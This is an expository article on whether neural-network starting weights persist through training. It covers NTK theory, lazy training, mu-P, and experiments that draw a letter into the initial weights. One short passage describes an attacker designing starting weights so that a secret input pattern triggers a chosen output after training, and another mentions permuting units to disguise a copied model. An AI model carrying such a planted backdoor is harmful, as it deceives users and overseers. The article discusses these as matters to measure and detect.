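# How much of a neural network's initialization persists after training, and why it matters

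## What it means for starting weights to persist

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights in many small steps until the function does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. The values of the weights before the first step are called the starting weights, or initialization. Unless training continues from an earlier network, these values usually come from a random number generator.

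If starting weights persist through training, someone who can detect them in a finished model can identify that model or work out which earlier model it came from. Someone who controls the starting weights may be able to hide something in them. How much persists is also evidence for or against the common claim that training overwrites what was in an AI model before.

### How training moves the weights

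A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The number of units in a layer is its width. A loss function turns the network's errors into a single number, the loss. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise for a small increase in each weight.

*Towards Guided Descent* (Nagwekar, 2025) writes the basic training rule as w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇ℓ(w(t)), which subtracts from the current weights the gradient times a small number η, the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of the training data, because the exact gradient takes too much computation. Since each step of plain SGD adds an update to the old weights, the trained weights equal the starting weights plus the sum of all the updates. The starting weights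 always remain a term in that sum, and the updates can only outweigh them or cancel them where the two happen to point in opposite directions.

Weight decay gradually removes the starting weights' contribution by shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each step. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) gives the step as w(t+1) = w(t) − ηu − ηλw(t), where η is the learning rate, u is the optimizer's update, and λ is the strength of the decay.

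Developers rarely train large models with plain SGD. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. This cancels the gradient's size, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. AdamW is Adam with weight decay as a separate term. Muon works on whole weight matrices. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, by factors called its singular values, and Muon replaces each update with a nearby matrix whose singular values are almost equal. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) describes Adam as the dominant choice for language models, though developers trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a version of Muon.

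### Why the start is random

If all the units in a layer began with the same weights, they would compute the same output, receive the same gradient and take the same step throughout training, so the layer would act as a single unit. The *Numerical Stability and Initialization* section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* checks this on a layer of 16 units. The largest difference between two units' gradients is 0.00 with constant weights and between 0.09 and 0.21 with random weights, depending on the software library. However, *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) reports that hardware noise alone can separate identical units, though unreliably. In several runs, the network had not fully recovered after 200 passes through the training data.

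The size of the random starting weights also matters. In the textbook's ten-layer network of width 256, starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 shrink the gradient's mean square by a factor of about 10^17 on its way back to the first layer, and the network's accuracy is still at chance after ten passes through the data. He initialization, the usual remedy for networks of this type, draws weights with variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. With it, the same network reaches 85 to 87% accuracy. A random start therefore has a scale, which a person chooses, and a particular draw, which the random number generator supplies, and varying the scale is a different experiment from varying the draw.

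The seed is the number that fixes the random number generator's output. Anyone with the seed and the original code can regenerate the starting weights exactly. Training also uses randomness elsewhere, especially in the order of the data, which can have its own seed.

Researchers who compare models with different seeds need to check that the models really had different starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) examined variants of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Three are labeled as having a different random start from the original model. Their files saved before training differ from the original's, but the files saved one step later match its weights exactly, so comparing these models with the original doesn't show the effect of a different start. Tang and colleagues also retrained the original model with the same start,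 data order and version of the training code, but on 8 processors instead of 32. In their test of how readily one model picks up another's traits, the copy and the original were no closer than two models with the same start but differently ordered data. Changing the number of processors changes the order in which the machine adds up gradients, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can grow over 143,000 steps.

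### Two meanings of "initialization"

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, starting from random weights. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further, starting from the pretrained weights, on a smaller and more specific set of examples. In papers, "initialization" can mean either set of starting weights.

The two starts persist to very different degrees. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured how far each training stage moved the weights of released language models, as a fraction of the weights' size at the start of that stage. Preference tuning, in which a model learns which of two answers to favour, moved them by 0.0001 to 0.001. Supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers, moved them by about 0.15. Long stretches at the end of pretraining moved them by about 0.37, which excludes any movement earlier in pretraining.

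*Bringing BNNs to Fast Event Processing* (Longour, Moreau and Davoine, 2026) compares random and pretrained starting weights in image classifiers whose weights can only be +1 or −1. It measures the share of weights that have the same sign after training as before. That share was 0.50 to 0.51 from random starts, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and 0.73 to 0.88 from weights pretrained on ordinary photographs. The pretrained networks trained for at most half as long, which may explain part of the gap.

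If a trace of the random start survives pretraining, ordinary fine-tuning will probably not remove it. A change 0.15 times the size of the pretrained weights, in a direction unrelated to the random start, lowers the weights' correlation with that start by only about 1% of its value. But a finding that fine-tuning barely moves pretrained weights is not evidence that the random start survived pretraining. Likewise, if pretraining erases the random start, it does not follow that fine-tuning erases what pretraining added.

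### Four questions and their measures

"Does the start persist?" can mean at least four things, and a network can give a yes to one and a no to another.

| Question | Measure | Value if nothing of the start remains |
|---|---|---|
| Are the trained numbers close to the starting ones? | Relative Frobenius distance | About √2, if the weights kept their overall size |
| Can a test find a trace? | Correlation between starting and trained weights | Within a few times 1/√N of zero, for N weights |
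| Does behaviour depend on the start? | Spread of mean test accuracy across starts | Zero, apart from noise |
| Does something planted survive? | Success rate of the planted behaviour | The rate in a model without the plant |

The relative Frobenius distance is ‖W − W₀‖ / ‖W₀‖, where W₀ is the starting weights, W is the trained weights, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses it to compare base models with their fine-tuned descendants. A distance of zero means the weights did not change. Two independent random starts of equal size are about √2 (1.41) apart, because in so many dimensions they are almost at right angles. Tang and colleagues found this value between models at step 0.

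The distance does not distinguish a change in direction from a change in length. In the one layer that *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) examined, the weight matrices grew by 81 to 89% over pretraining. A matrix that grew by 85% without changing direction would be at a distance of 0.85 from its start and still correlate perfectly with it. In Pythia-160M, weight decay shrinks some rows of the vocabulary table almost without changing their direction. These rows correspond to no word in the training data and so receive no gradient from it. Tang and colleagues found that their cosine similarity with their starting values was still above 0.999999997 at the end of training.

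Distance and correlation both compare weights by position, so they work only if a layer's units stay in the same order. Reordering the units along with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged, a property called permutation symmetry, but it can raise the distance to about √2 and reduce the correlation to about zero. Training does not reorder units, but someone could do so to disguise a copied model.

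In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measure persistence in a network's behaviour with a quantity they call initialization memory. They train networks from many starting scales with ten seeds at each, average the test accuracy over the seeds, and subtract the lowest average from the highest. Because it averages over seeds, this measure captures the effect of the scale but not of the particular random draw. Accuracy can also miss differences in behaviour, since two models that are each right on 90% of inputs may disagree on as many as 20% of them. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) uses a finer comparison, the average divergence between two models' predicted probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word). Such a difference is evidence about the starting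 weights only if both models saw the data in the same order.

Planted behaviour requires a different measure of persistence. Suppose an attacker sets the starting weights so that, after training, a secret pattern in the input will produce a chosen output. The measure is the share of inputs with the pattern that produce that output after training, compared with the same share in a model without the planted behaviour. A high rate shows that starting weights can be designed so that a behaviour survives training, but it is little evidence of how much an ordinary random initialization persists.

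### Why a trace is not influence

If a network's N starting weights are independent random draws and its trained weights are unrelated to them, the correlation between the two will still differ from zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. For 10^8 weights that is 0.0001, so a correlation of 0.01 is 100 standard deviations from zero, too far for chance to be a plausible explanation. But a correlation of r accounts for only r² of the variance, which here is 0.0001, so using the starting weights to predict the trained ones would reduce the squared error by only 0.01%.

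With more weights, the same correlation is stronger evidence that the starting weights persist, but the effect is no larger. In a network of 10,000 weights, the same correlation of 0.01 would be only one standard deviation from zero and could easily be due to chance.

Binary networks show how easily the existence of a trace can be confused with its size. Longour and colleagues conclude that training "fully discards" the random start. In two of their three architectures, the average agreement between starting and trained weights is 0.500, the level expected by chance. In the third, BNext, it is 0.504 on one dataset and 0.508 on the other. BNext has 67 million parameters, and if most of them are binary weights, an agreement of 0.508 is on the order of 100 standard deviations above chance. But it corresponds to a correlation of only 0.016, so the starting weights account for about 0.03% of the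 variance. Unless the excess is an artefact of the counting, BNext retains a trace of its random start, though "discarded" is still a fair description for most purposes.

The 1/√N figure holds as long as the starting weights are independent draws, whatever structure the trained weights have. Pretrained starting weights don't meet that condition. Two models trained separately on similar text might have similar weights even if they are unrelated, so a test of ancestry in this case needs another baseline, such as pairs of models with no common ancestor.

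A small correlation does not prove that the starting weights had little influence, either. Shiromani compared actual training updates with random changes of the same size and measured how much each shifted the model's predictions. Preference tuning moved the weights by a thousandth or less, but it shifted the predictions roughly 400 to 20,000 times as much as a random change did. Updates from late in pretraining were far larger, yet on ordinary prose they shifted the predictions no more than random changes did. The share of the weights that a factor accounts for is therefore a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, so the third question in the table needs separate experiments.

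### Two opposed intuitions

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) disputes what it calls the prevailing view of language models, that a new network is a blank slate that data fills. A milder form of this view is common among people who train large models. As Das and colleagues describe it, they choose the starting weights to keep training stable and do not expect the choice to leave a lasting preference in the trained model.

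The opposite view is that training only slightly adjusts the weights it starts from. This is often true of the weight values in fine-tuning, as Shiromani's measurements show, but it looks much less likely for pretraining. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports large relative distances between the random start and later checkpoints. *Representational drift in a code model* reports that 20,000 to 30,000 steps early in that model's pretraining moved a typical weight by about 0.03. For comparison, He initialization would give a unit with 4,096 inputs starting weights of about 0.022.

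Weights that move far during training have undergone more than a small adjustment, but they can still retain a trace of their starting values. If training added an unrelated change ten times the size of the starting weights, the final weights would still have a correlation of about 0.1 with the starting ones. In a network of 10^8 weights, that is about 1,000 times the standard deviation expected for unrelated weights. For random starts, the small-adjustment view has been proved in one setting, networks with extremely wide layers.

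## Theory: why very wide networks stay near their starting weights

In a very wide network, tiny changes to many weights can add up to a large change in the output. Training can therefore fit the data while every weight stays close to its random starting value, and the output depends almost linearly on the weights throughout training. Researchers call this the lazy regime. In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved the central result in the limit of infinite width.

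### The first-order expansion

Write f(x; w) for the output of a network with weights w on input x, and w₀ for the starting weights. For weights near w₀,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀).

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output, not of the loss. The right-hand side is the network's linearization around its starting weights, which is linear in the weights but usually not in the input. Any smooth model stays close to its linearization for the first few training steps, and a lazy model stays close throughout training. A theorem about models that imitate other models with the same starting weights relies on the same expansion.

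Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors on training inputs xᵢ with targets yᵢ. One step of gradient descent then changes the weights by −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ). Putting this change into the expansion gives the change in the output on any input x:

Δf(x) ≈ −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. If K(x, xᵢ) is large, correcting an error on xᵢ also changes the output on x a lot. For a finite set of training inputs, K is a matrix with one entry for each pair of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if this matrix is positive definite, then for any pattern of training errors, some movement of the weights can correct it.

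K generally changes as the weights change, which makes training hard to analyse. If K keeps its starting value, the equation has an exact solution, in which the training errors after time t are e^(−ηKt) times the starting errors. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, also derive the prediction on a new input. After long training it is

f(x) = kK⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − kK⁻¹f₀(X)],

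where k holds the kernel values between x and the training inputs X, y holds the targets, and f₀ is the network's output before training. The bracket is what remains of the untrained network's output. It is zero on the training inputs and usually not zero elsewhere, so networks with different seeds agree on the training data and differ somewhat on new inputs. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of width 8,192 on 128 examples, and the mean and spread of their outputs followed the formulas throughout training.

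### Why the kernel stays nearly constant

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, work through a small case that shows the mechanism. The network has one hidden layer of m units and takes a single number as input:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢx).

Each vᵢ is fixed at +1 or −1, σ is a smooth function, and only the weights wᵢ train, starting from random values of size about 1. The derivative of the output with respect to wᵢ is vᵢσ′(wᵢx)x/√m, so the kernel is

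K(x, x′) = xx′ · (1/m) Σᵢ σ′(wᵢx) σ′(wᵢx′).

The kernel is an average over m independent units. As m grows, the average settles on a value that doesn't depend on the random draw. Each derivative is proportional to 1/√m, so training moves each weight by an amount of order 1/√m. With a million units, for example, weights that start at about 1 move by thousandths. Each term in the average changes by about as much as the weights do, so the kernel changes by at most order 1/√m.

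Jacot and colleagues proved both parts for deep, fully connected networks. As the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, the kernel at the start converges to a fixed limit and stays there during training. The limit depends on the network's depth, the function σ and the variance of the starting weights. The scale of the random start therefore affects how the network learns, but in the limit the seed affects only the untrained output f₀, so it changes the trained network only through the bracket in the formula above. Lazy networks keep their starting weights almost unchanged, so two with different seeds end training about √2 apart in relative Frobenius distance, as they began, but they learn in nearly the same way.

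*Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) bounds the change in the kernel for networks that keep all their weights frozen and train only their biases, the constants added to each unit's input sum. A ReLU unit outputs zero when this sum is negative and passes it on unchanged when it is positive. With only the biases trained, the kernel for two inputs is proportional to the share of units active on both, so it changes only when a unit switches on or off. The paper proves that, in a network of width m, the number of units that switch on or off for a given training input is at most of order √m. This number can grow with width, but the share of units that switch shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, and so does the change in the kernel.

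### How far the weights move

Such small movements can still change the output because they are coordinated. In the one-layer example, each of m weights moves by about 1/√m, and each unit of movement changes the output by about 1/√m. If these changes in output all have the same sign, they add up to about m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1. Random movements of the same size would mostly cancel and change the output by only about 1/√m.

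Lee and colleagues proved that when a deep network is trained on squared loss with a small enough learning rate, the total distance its weights travel stays bounded as the width n grows. They use a convention in which every weight starts with a size of about 1. A middle layer has n² weights, so its Frobenius norm is about n and its relative distance from the start shrinks as 1/n. The first and last layers each have a fixed multiple of n weights, so their relative distance shrinks as 1/√n. The measured changes followed these rates in networks with three hidden layers, after 131,072 training steps on 128 images of handwritten digits.

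If training moves the weights by a relative distance of 0.01, their correlation with the starting weights is still at least 0.9999. A test for traces of the initialization would therefore be trivial to pass in the lazy regime.

### Making almost any model lazy

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed that multiplying a model's output by a large number α can also put almost any smooth model in this "lazy" regime, whatever its width.

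Let h(w) be the model's output. Suppose we train αh(w) instead and divide the loss by α² to keep training speed comparable. Changing αh by a given amount requires changing h by only 1/α of that amount, so the weights need to move only about 1/α as far. Over such a short distance, the slope of h hardly changes. For a fixed training time, Chizat and colleagues prove that the weights move by order 1/α and that their path differs from the linearized model's path by only about 1/α². The final outputs of the two models differ by about 1/α.

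The proof requires the starting output to be zero, because multiplying a nonzero output by α would make the starting error very large. One way to get a zero output is to subtract the untrained model's output. Another is to pair every hidden unit with one that has the same incoming weights and the opposite outgoing weight, so that the two cancel at the start.

For squared loss, they summarize the condition for laziness as

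κ = ‖h(w₀) − y‖ × ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖² ≪ 1.

The first factor is the distance from the starting output to the target. The second is the model's curvature, D²h, divided by the square of its slope, Dh. If the starting output is zero, multiplying the model by α divides κ by α.

A larger random start can have the same effect. In a ReLU network with q layers and no biases, multiplying all the starting weights by λ multiplies the output by λ^q. This makes training lazier, provided that the starting output stays bounded. Chizat and colleagues tested this on two-layer networks trained to imitate a small network with three hidden units. When the starting weights were small, the units moved to match those of the target network, but when they were large, the network fitted the training data with barely any change to its weights and did worse on new data.

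They also tested whether laziness could explain the success of practical image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained widened versions of two common architectures both normally and with α set to 10 million. With the large α, test accuracy fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for a ResNet. The lazy versions reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their own training data, so part of the gap comes from slow optimization rather than a limit on what linearized models can represent. Even so, laziness alone clearly does not explain the accuracy of the normally trained networks.

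### Why small changes in individual weights are not the explanation

Liu and colleagues showed that small weight changes only partly explain why the kernel stays constant. A common explanation is that these changes are too small to take the network out of the region where its linearization is accurate.

In the one-layer example, each of the m weights moves by about 1/√m. The squared length of the whole change is the sum of m terms of size about 1/m, so it is about 1 at any width. It cannot shrink to zero, because the weights must travel at least the required change in the output divided by the steepest slope, and neither quantity vanishes as the network widens.

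The linearization error depends on this whole distance. To leading order, the error is ½(w − w₀)ᵀH(w − w₀), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to pairs of weights. The size of this term is at most half the squared distance times the spectral norm of H. Because the squared distance stays at about 1, the error can vanish only if H does.

In the example, each hidden weight affects only its own unit, so H is diagonal, with entries vᵢσ″(wᵢx)x²/√m. Its spectral norm is the largest of these in absolute value, which is of order 1/√m. But the slope adds up contributions from all the units and stays at about 1. As m grows, the network therefore becomes linear across a ball of any fixed radius around the start, which is why the kernel stays constant.

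Rescaling by a large α makes the first factor of κ small, because it is equivalent to shrinking the targets towards a starting output of zero. An ordinary wide network instead starts with outputs and errors of about 1, and its κ is small because its curvature is small relative to its slope.

Liu and colleagues show that a wide network with a nonlinear function on its output, or with one narrow layer in the middle, generally does not have a constant kernel, even though each weight may move very little. Small movements of individual weights therefore do not establish that a network is lazy.

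Even with this correction, the weights stay numerically close to their starting values. The starting weight vector in the example has length √m, so a change of length 1 is a relative distance of only 1/√m. That change is small compared with the weights but large enough to alter the function.

### One update, two measures of size

The choice between Frobenius norm and spectral norm matters in the same way for a weight matrix. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) gives the general conversion between them. For example, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs might have random starting weights with a typical size of 1/√4096, or 1/64.

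| Matrix | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Typical entry | Relative distance it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | About 2 | 64 | 1/64 | – |
| Rank-one update | 1 | 1 | 1/4096 | 1/64 (0.016) |
| Orthogonal update | 1 | 64 | 1/64 | 1 |

The output of a rank-one matrix depends only on the input's component along one direction. If the layer's input lies in that direction, a rank-one update of spectral norm 1 changes the output by a vector as long as the input. The random starting matrix also produces an output about as long as its input, so the update can change the layer's output by about as much as the starting matrix contributes, while the weights move by only 1.6% in Frobenius norm. If the update is unrelated to the starting weights, the correlation between the starting and new weights is still 0.9999.

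An orthogonal update of the same spectral norm changes the output by a vector of the same length for every input. It therefore alters the matrix in all 4,096 directions, and the change is as large as the matrix itself. If the update is unrelated to the starting weights, the correlation between the starting and updated weights falls to about 0.71.

Gradient descent tends to produce low-rank updates. For a single training example, the update to a layer is exactly rank one, in the direction of the layer's input. For larger batches, Yang and colleagues measured the updates' stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, and found that it stayed below 10 in layers of width 300. Muon's updates have nearly equal singular values, so they are much closer to orthogonal. For the same spectral norm, a Muon step therefore moves the weights much further in Frobenius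 norm than a gradient descent step does.

A layer can thus learn new features even though its weights barely move. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about monitoring. When the total change is small in Frobenius norm, statistics computed from the raw weights mostly describe the random initialization, even if the network's function is changing. Subtracting an earlier checkpoint from the current weights removes the initialization exactly and leaves only the change made by training between the two.

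### Wide networks that do learn features

Lazy training is one of several limits a network can approach as its width grows. The limit depends on the network's parameterization, the rule for how each layer's starting scale and learning rate change with width.

In the mean-field limit, a network with one hidden layer divides the sum over its m units by m instead of √m. Each unit then has so little influence that changing the output requires all of them to move by an amount that does not shrink with width, so the relative distance from the starting weights does not shrink either. Chizat and colleagues compared the two scalings on inputs with 100 dimensions. As the network widened, test error stayed close to zero when they divided by m, but the network generalized poorly when they divided by √m.

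Maximal update parameterization (μP) extends this idea to deep networks. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) introduced it as a rule for updating every weight matrix as much as possible without making the network's internal values or outputs grow without bound. For networks with one hidden layer, it reduces to the mean-field limit, according to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026).

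Yang and colleagues derive μP from a condition on the spectral norm. For a square hidden layer, the starting matrix and its update should both have a spectral norm of about 1 at any width. Jacot and colleagues' parameterization fails this condition. Its output layer starts √n times larger than in μP, so the gradients reaching the hidden layers are also √n times larger, but the learning rate for those layers is n times smaller. The update therefore has a spectral norm of 1/√n, which vanishes as the network widens. Shrinking the network's output and adjusting the learning rate turns this parameterization into μP. Doing so is the reverse of making a model lazy with a large α.

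Both the lazy parameterization and μP keep a wide hidden layer near its starting weights. If the updates are low-rank, the relative Frobenius distance from the starting weights in a layer of width n is about 1/n in the lazy case and about 1/√n under μP. At width 4,096 these distances are 0.0002 and 0.016, and in both cases the trained weights have a correlation above 0.999 with the starting weights. So a small Frobenius distance is not evidence that a network was lazy.

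Under μP, the first and last layers behave differently from the layers between them. An output layer with a single output changes by an amount comparable to its starting size. The first layer changes by a fraction of its starting size that depends on the number of inputs and does not shrink as the network widens. The theory therefore predicts that the initial random weights persist most in the large matrices in the middle of the network.

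Yang and colleagues tested the hidden-layer predictions on three-layer networks of widths from 16 to 4,096, trained to tell aeroplanes from cars in 200 images. Under μP, the relative change in the hidden features and the spectral-norm change in the middle weight matrix stayed roughly constant across widths, while the Frobenius-norm change in that matrix shrank with width. Under the lazy parameterization, the changes in features and in spectral norm both shrank as 1/√n. The task was small, but the experiment directly shows substantial feature learning in layers whose weights stayed numerically close to their starting values.

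### How well NTK predictions match real networks

Early experiments gave some support to the lazy picture. Lee and colleagues found that a wide residual network with 1,024 channels per layer trained much like its linearization on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. However, they used small learning rates, and the mismatch between the network and its linearization grew with dataset size and shrank with width.

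Whether the weights stay near their starting values also depends on the loss function. Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy loss, which penalizes the network for assigning low probability to the right answer. If the target gives one answer a probability of 1, the network can keep reducing the loss by making its raw outputs ever larger. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, explain that this eventually takes the weights out of the lazy regime. They prove that wide networks stay lazy with either a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting values or a target that gives every possible answer some probability. The first result does not cover ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero.

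Under cross-entropy loss, even an infinitely wide network can leave the lazy regime. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) restates the usual result that, under the standard parameterization, hidden features in the infinite-width limit stay essentially at their random initial values. But *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) shows that this depends on how the learning rate scales with the width n. If the rate shrinks as 1/√n rather than 1/n, the raw outputs diverge as n grows, but training under cross-entropy remains stable and the network learns features.

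The classic theorems hold depth fixed while width grows. In *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022) let depth and width grow together in fully connected ReLU networks. They find that the kernel can stay constant during training only if the starting weights have a variance below 2/n. He initialization uses exactly 2/n, and at that variance the kernel's random variation between seeds grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. By their formula, with a fixed number of inputs, the kernel's mean square is about 1.04 times its squared mean when the ratio is 0.01, and about 56 times when the ratio is 1. Networks with He initialization therefore start close to the classic limit if they are much wider than they are deep, but far from it if their depth equals their width.

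Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, tested the theory directly and found that even shallow networks matched it poorly. They trained networks of width 10,000, wider than most practical layers, on simulated data and compared them with the corresponding kernel formulas. The networks' average error was about 0.2, against 0.063 for the kernel used to generate the data. Using that kernel's own data favours the kernel, and the networks may not have finished training, but the theory predicts that the two methods should give the same answers.

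In some networks the kernel changes early and then settles. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel on ten inputs while a vision transformer trained for 800 passes through the data. Most of the change came in the first 50 passes, and from pass 219 onwards the kernel looked almost the same. Ten inputs are a small sample, and a kernel can also stop changing because the weights have stopped moving. If the result reflects lazy training, the network was lazy around weights it reached partway through training rather than around its random starting weights.

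Researchers now think practical networks do learn features. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* suggests two plausible reasons they depart from the lazy limit: they have finite width, and they train with larger steps than the theorems allow.

The theory may fit fine-tuning better. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable in sufficiently wide networks with transformer decoders that start from pretrained weights. This is consistent with the tiny weight changes that Shiromani measured in preference tuning, though small changes alone do not prove that a model is lazy. The weights that persist in fine-tuning are the pretrained ones.

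### What the theory does not establish about practical models

Large width alone does not guarantee that a trained model stays close to its random start. The lazy theorems leave out weight decay, and in both the lazy and the μP analysis the amount of training stays fixed as width grows, whereas language models train for very many steps. A sum of many low-rank updates can have high rank if the updates point in different directions, and its Frobenius norm can then grow to match that of the starting matrix. The large distances researchers have measured in pretraining suggest that something like this happens, so neither 1/n nor 1/√n is a safe estimate for a pretrained language model.

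A network can learn features and still keep much of its random start. Under μP, hidden features change substantially while the middle layers keep almost all of their starting values. The poor accuracy of lazy image classifiers is evidence that good networks leave the lazy regime, but it does not measure how far their weights moved or whether any trace of the starting values remains. Measuring that requires comparing a network's weights before and after training, for instance by drawing a visible mark in the starting weights and checking whether training erases it.

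## Experiments with a visible mark drawn in the starting weights

Researchers can display a weight matrix as an image with one pixel per weight. Drawing a pattern in that image before training gives a simple test of how far training moves the weights. Two groups have tried this with the letter "a". In wide networks, the letter was still visible after gradient descent in both groups' experiments, but one group erased it by changing the optimizer.

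### A letter that lasted 1,000 epochs

In *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) trained fully connected networks with two equally wide hidden layers of ReLU units. The width ranged from 10 to 1,000 units across networks. They used SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128 images. The starting weights came from Glorot initialization, which draws each weight uniformly from a range that narrows as the layers get wider. Between two layers of 512 units, the range is about ±0.077.

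The researchers drew a letter in the matrix connecting the two hidden layers by setting every weight outside the letter's shape to zero. This left ordinary random weights in the shape of the letter on a background of zeros. Training could still change the zeros, so the letter would disappear if the background filled in.

They trained the marked networks on HASYv2, a set of about 150,000 small black-and-white images of handwritten symbols in 369 classes. With 512 units per layer, the letter was still clearly visible after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), or about 1.2 million steps, and showed no sign of fading. The loss contained no penalty on the size of the weights, so nothing steadily shrank the weights that the data did not affect. Networks reached about the same loss with the letter, with another shape or with no mark.

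With 256 units per layer, the loss fell at first and then jumped, and further training did not bring it back down. The letter faded gradually before the jump and changed most during it. Jesus and colleagues attribute the jump to overshooting, in which a training step moves the weights past a region of low loss.

They repeated the training ten times at each width. Networks with more than about 300 units per layer never diverged in this way, while somewhat narrower ones eventually did. The narrowest networks mostly did not diverge, but they never reached a low loss, and their weights drifted far from their starting values. The threshold of 300 is specific to this architecture and dataset. On two easier image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing), the group saw no such jump at any width.

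### What happened to individual weights

Jesus and colleagues also plotted the final value of each weight in the 512-unit network against its starting value. For any starting value, the most common final value was that same value, and most weights changed very little or not at all. Weights that started with large positive or negative values were more likely to change, and they tended to keep their sign and grow in magnitude.

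The group's explanation is that some weights happen to start out slightly better suited to a feature of the data. Training strengthens them a little more than the others at each step, and this advantage adds up over many epochs. Larger starting weights would be more likely to benefit. The plot is consistent with this explanation but does not test it.

In wide networks, a line through the most common final values had a slope very close to 1 in every layer, even after very long training. Below about 300 units, the slope moved away from 1 and varied a lot between runs. The most common value can stay the same even when a minority of weights change a lot, so a large change in a few important weights would not show up in either the slope or the letter.

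Wider networks also needed less movement per weight to reach a given loss. Part of this is automatic, because Glorot initialization gives wider layers smaller starting weights. On MNIST's 784-pixel images, the typical starting weight in a network of width 1,000 is about half as large as in one of width 10. Absolute movement would therefore fall somewhat even if relative movement stayed the same.

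### Are good solutions only near the start?

In these experiments, every network that reached a low loss and kept it ended close to its starting weights. Jesus and colleagues proposed that SGD can find good solutions only near where it starts. In the journal version, *Effect of Initial Configuration of Weights on Training and Function* (2021), Jesus, Antunes and colleagues keep the hypothesis but describe the result as a strong correlation. They add that validating it would take other initialization methods and datasets.

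The correlation has other possible explanations. When a network diverges, oversized steps both raise the loss and move the weights far from their starting values, so the distance may not have caused the high loss. A network with ten units per layer may do badly because it is too small, wherever its weights end up. Every network used SGD at one learning rate, so the experiments cannot show whether good solutions are rare far from the starting weights or SGD tends to stop at nearby ones.

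### Erasing the letter with a different optimizer

Bernstein and Newhouse (2025), in *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, changed the optimizer. They drew an "a" in the square middle matrix of ReLU networks with width 1,024, three weight matrices and no biases. The letter was made of zeros on a random background, the reverse of the earlier design. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 steps with batches of 1,024 images (about 20 epochs) at each of ten learning rates from 1/64 to 8.

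Gradient descent left the letter drawn in the starting weights in place. A method called dualized gradient descent erased it at the highest stable learning rate. The dualized method also reached higher training accuracy.

Among all updates with the same spectral norm, dualization chooses the one that lowers the loss fastest, judging by the gradient alone. Any gradient matrix G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains its singular values and U and V contain the corresponding output and input directions. The best update is −UVᵀ times the chosen norm, which keeps the gradient's directions but makes all the nonzero singular values equal. Muon, which grew out of this work, does much the same.

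Computing U and V directly is slow, so Bernstein and Newhouse approximate UVᵀ by scaling the gradient down and then repeating a short calculation. In the letter experiment, they applied this rule ten times:

X ← 3X − 3.2 XXᵀX + 1.2 (XXᵀ)²X.

The rule keeps the directions the same and changes each singular value s to 3s − 3.2s³ + 1.2s⁵. A value of 1 stays at 1, and a very small value roughly triples. After ten rounds, even a value of 0.0001 grows to about 1. Directions that contribute almost nothing to the gradient therefore contribute as much to the update as the strongest ones.

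### Why the rank of the updates matters

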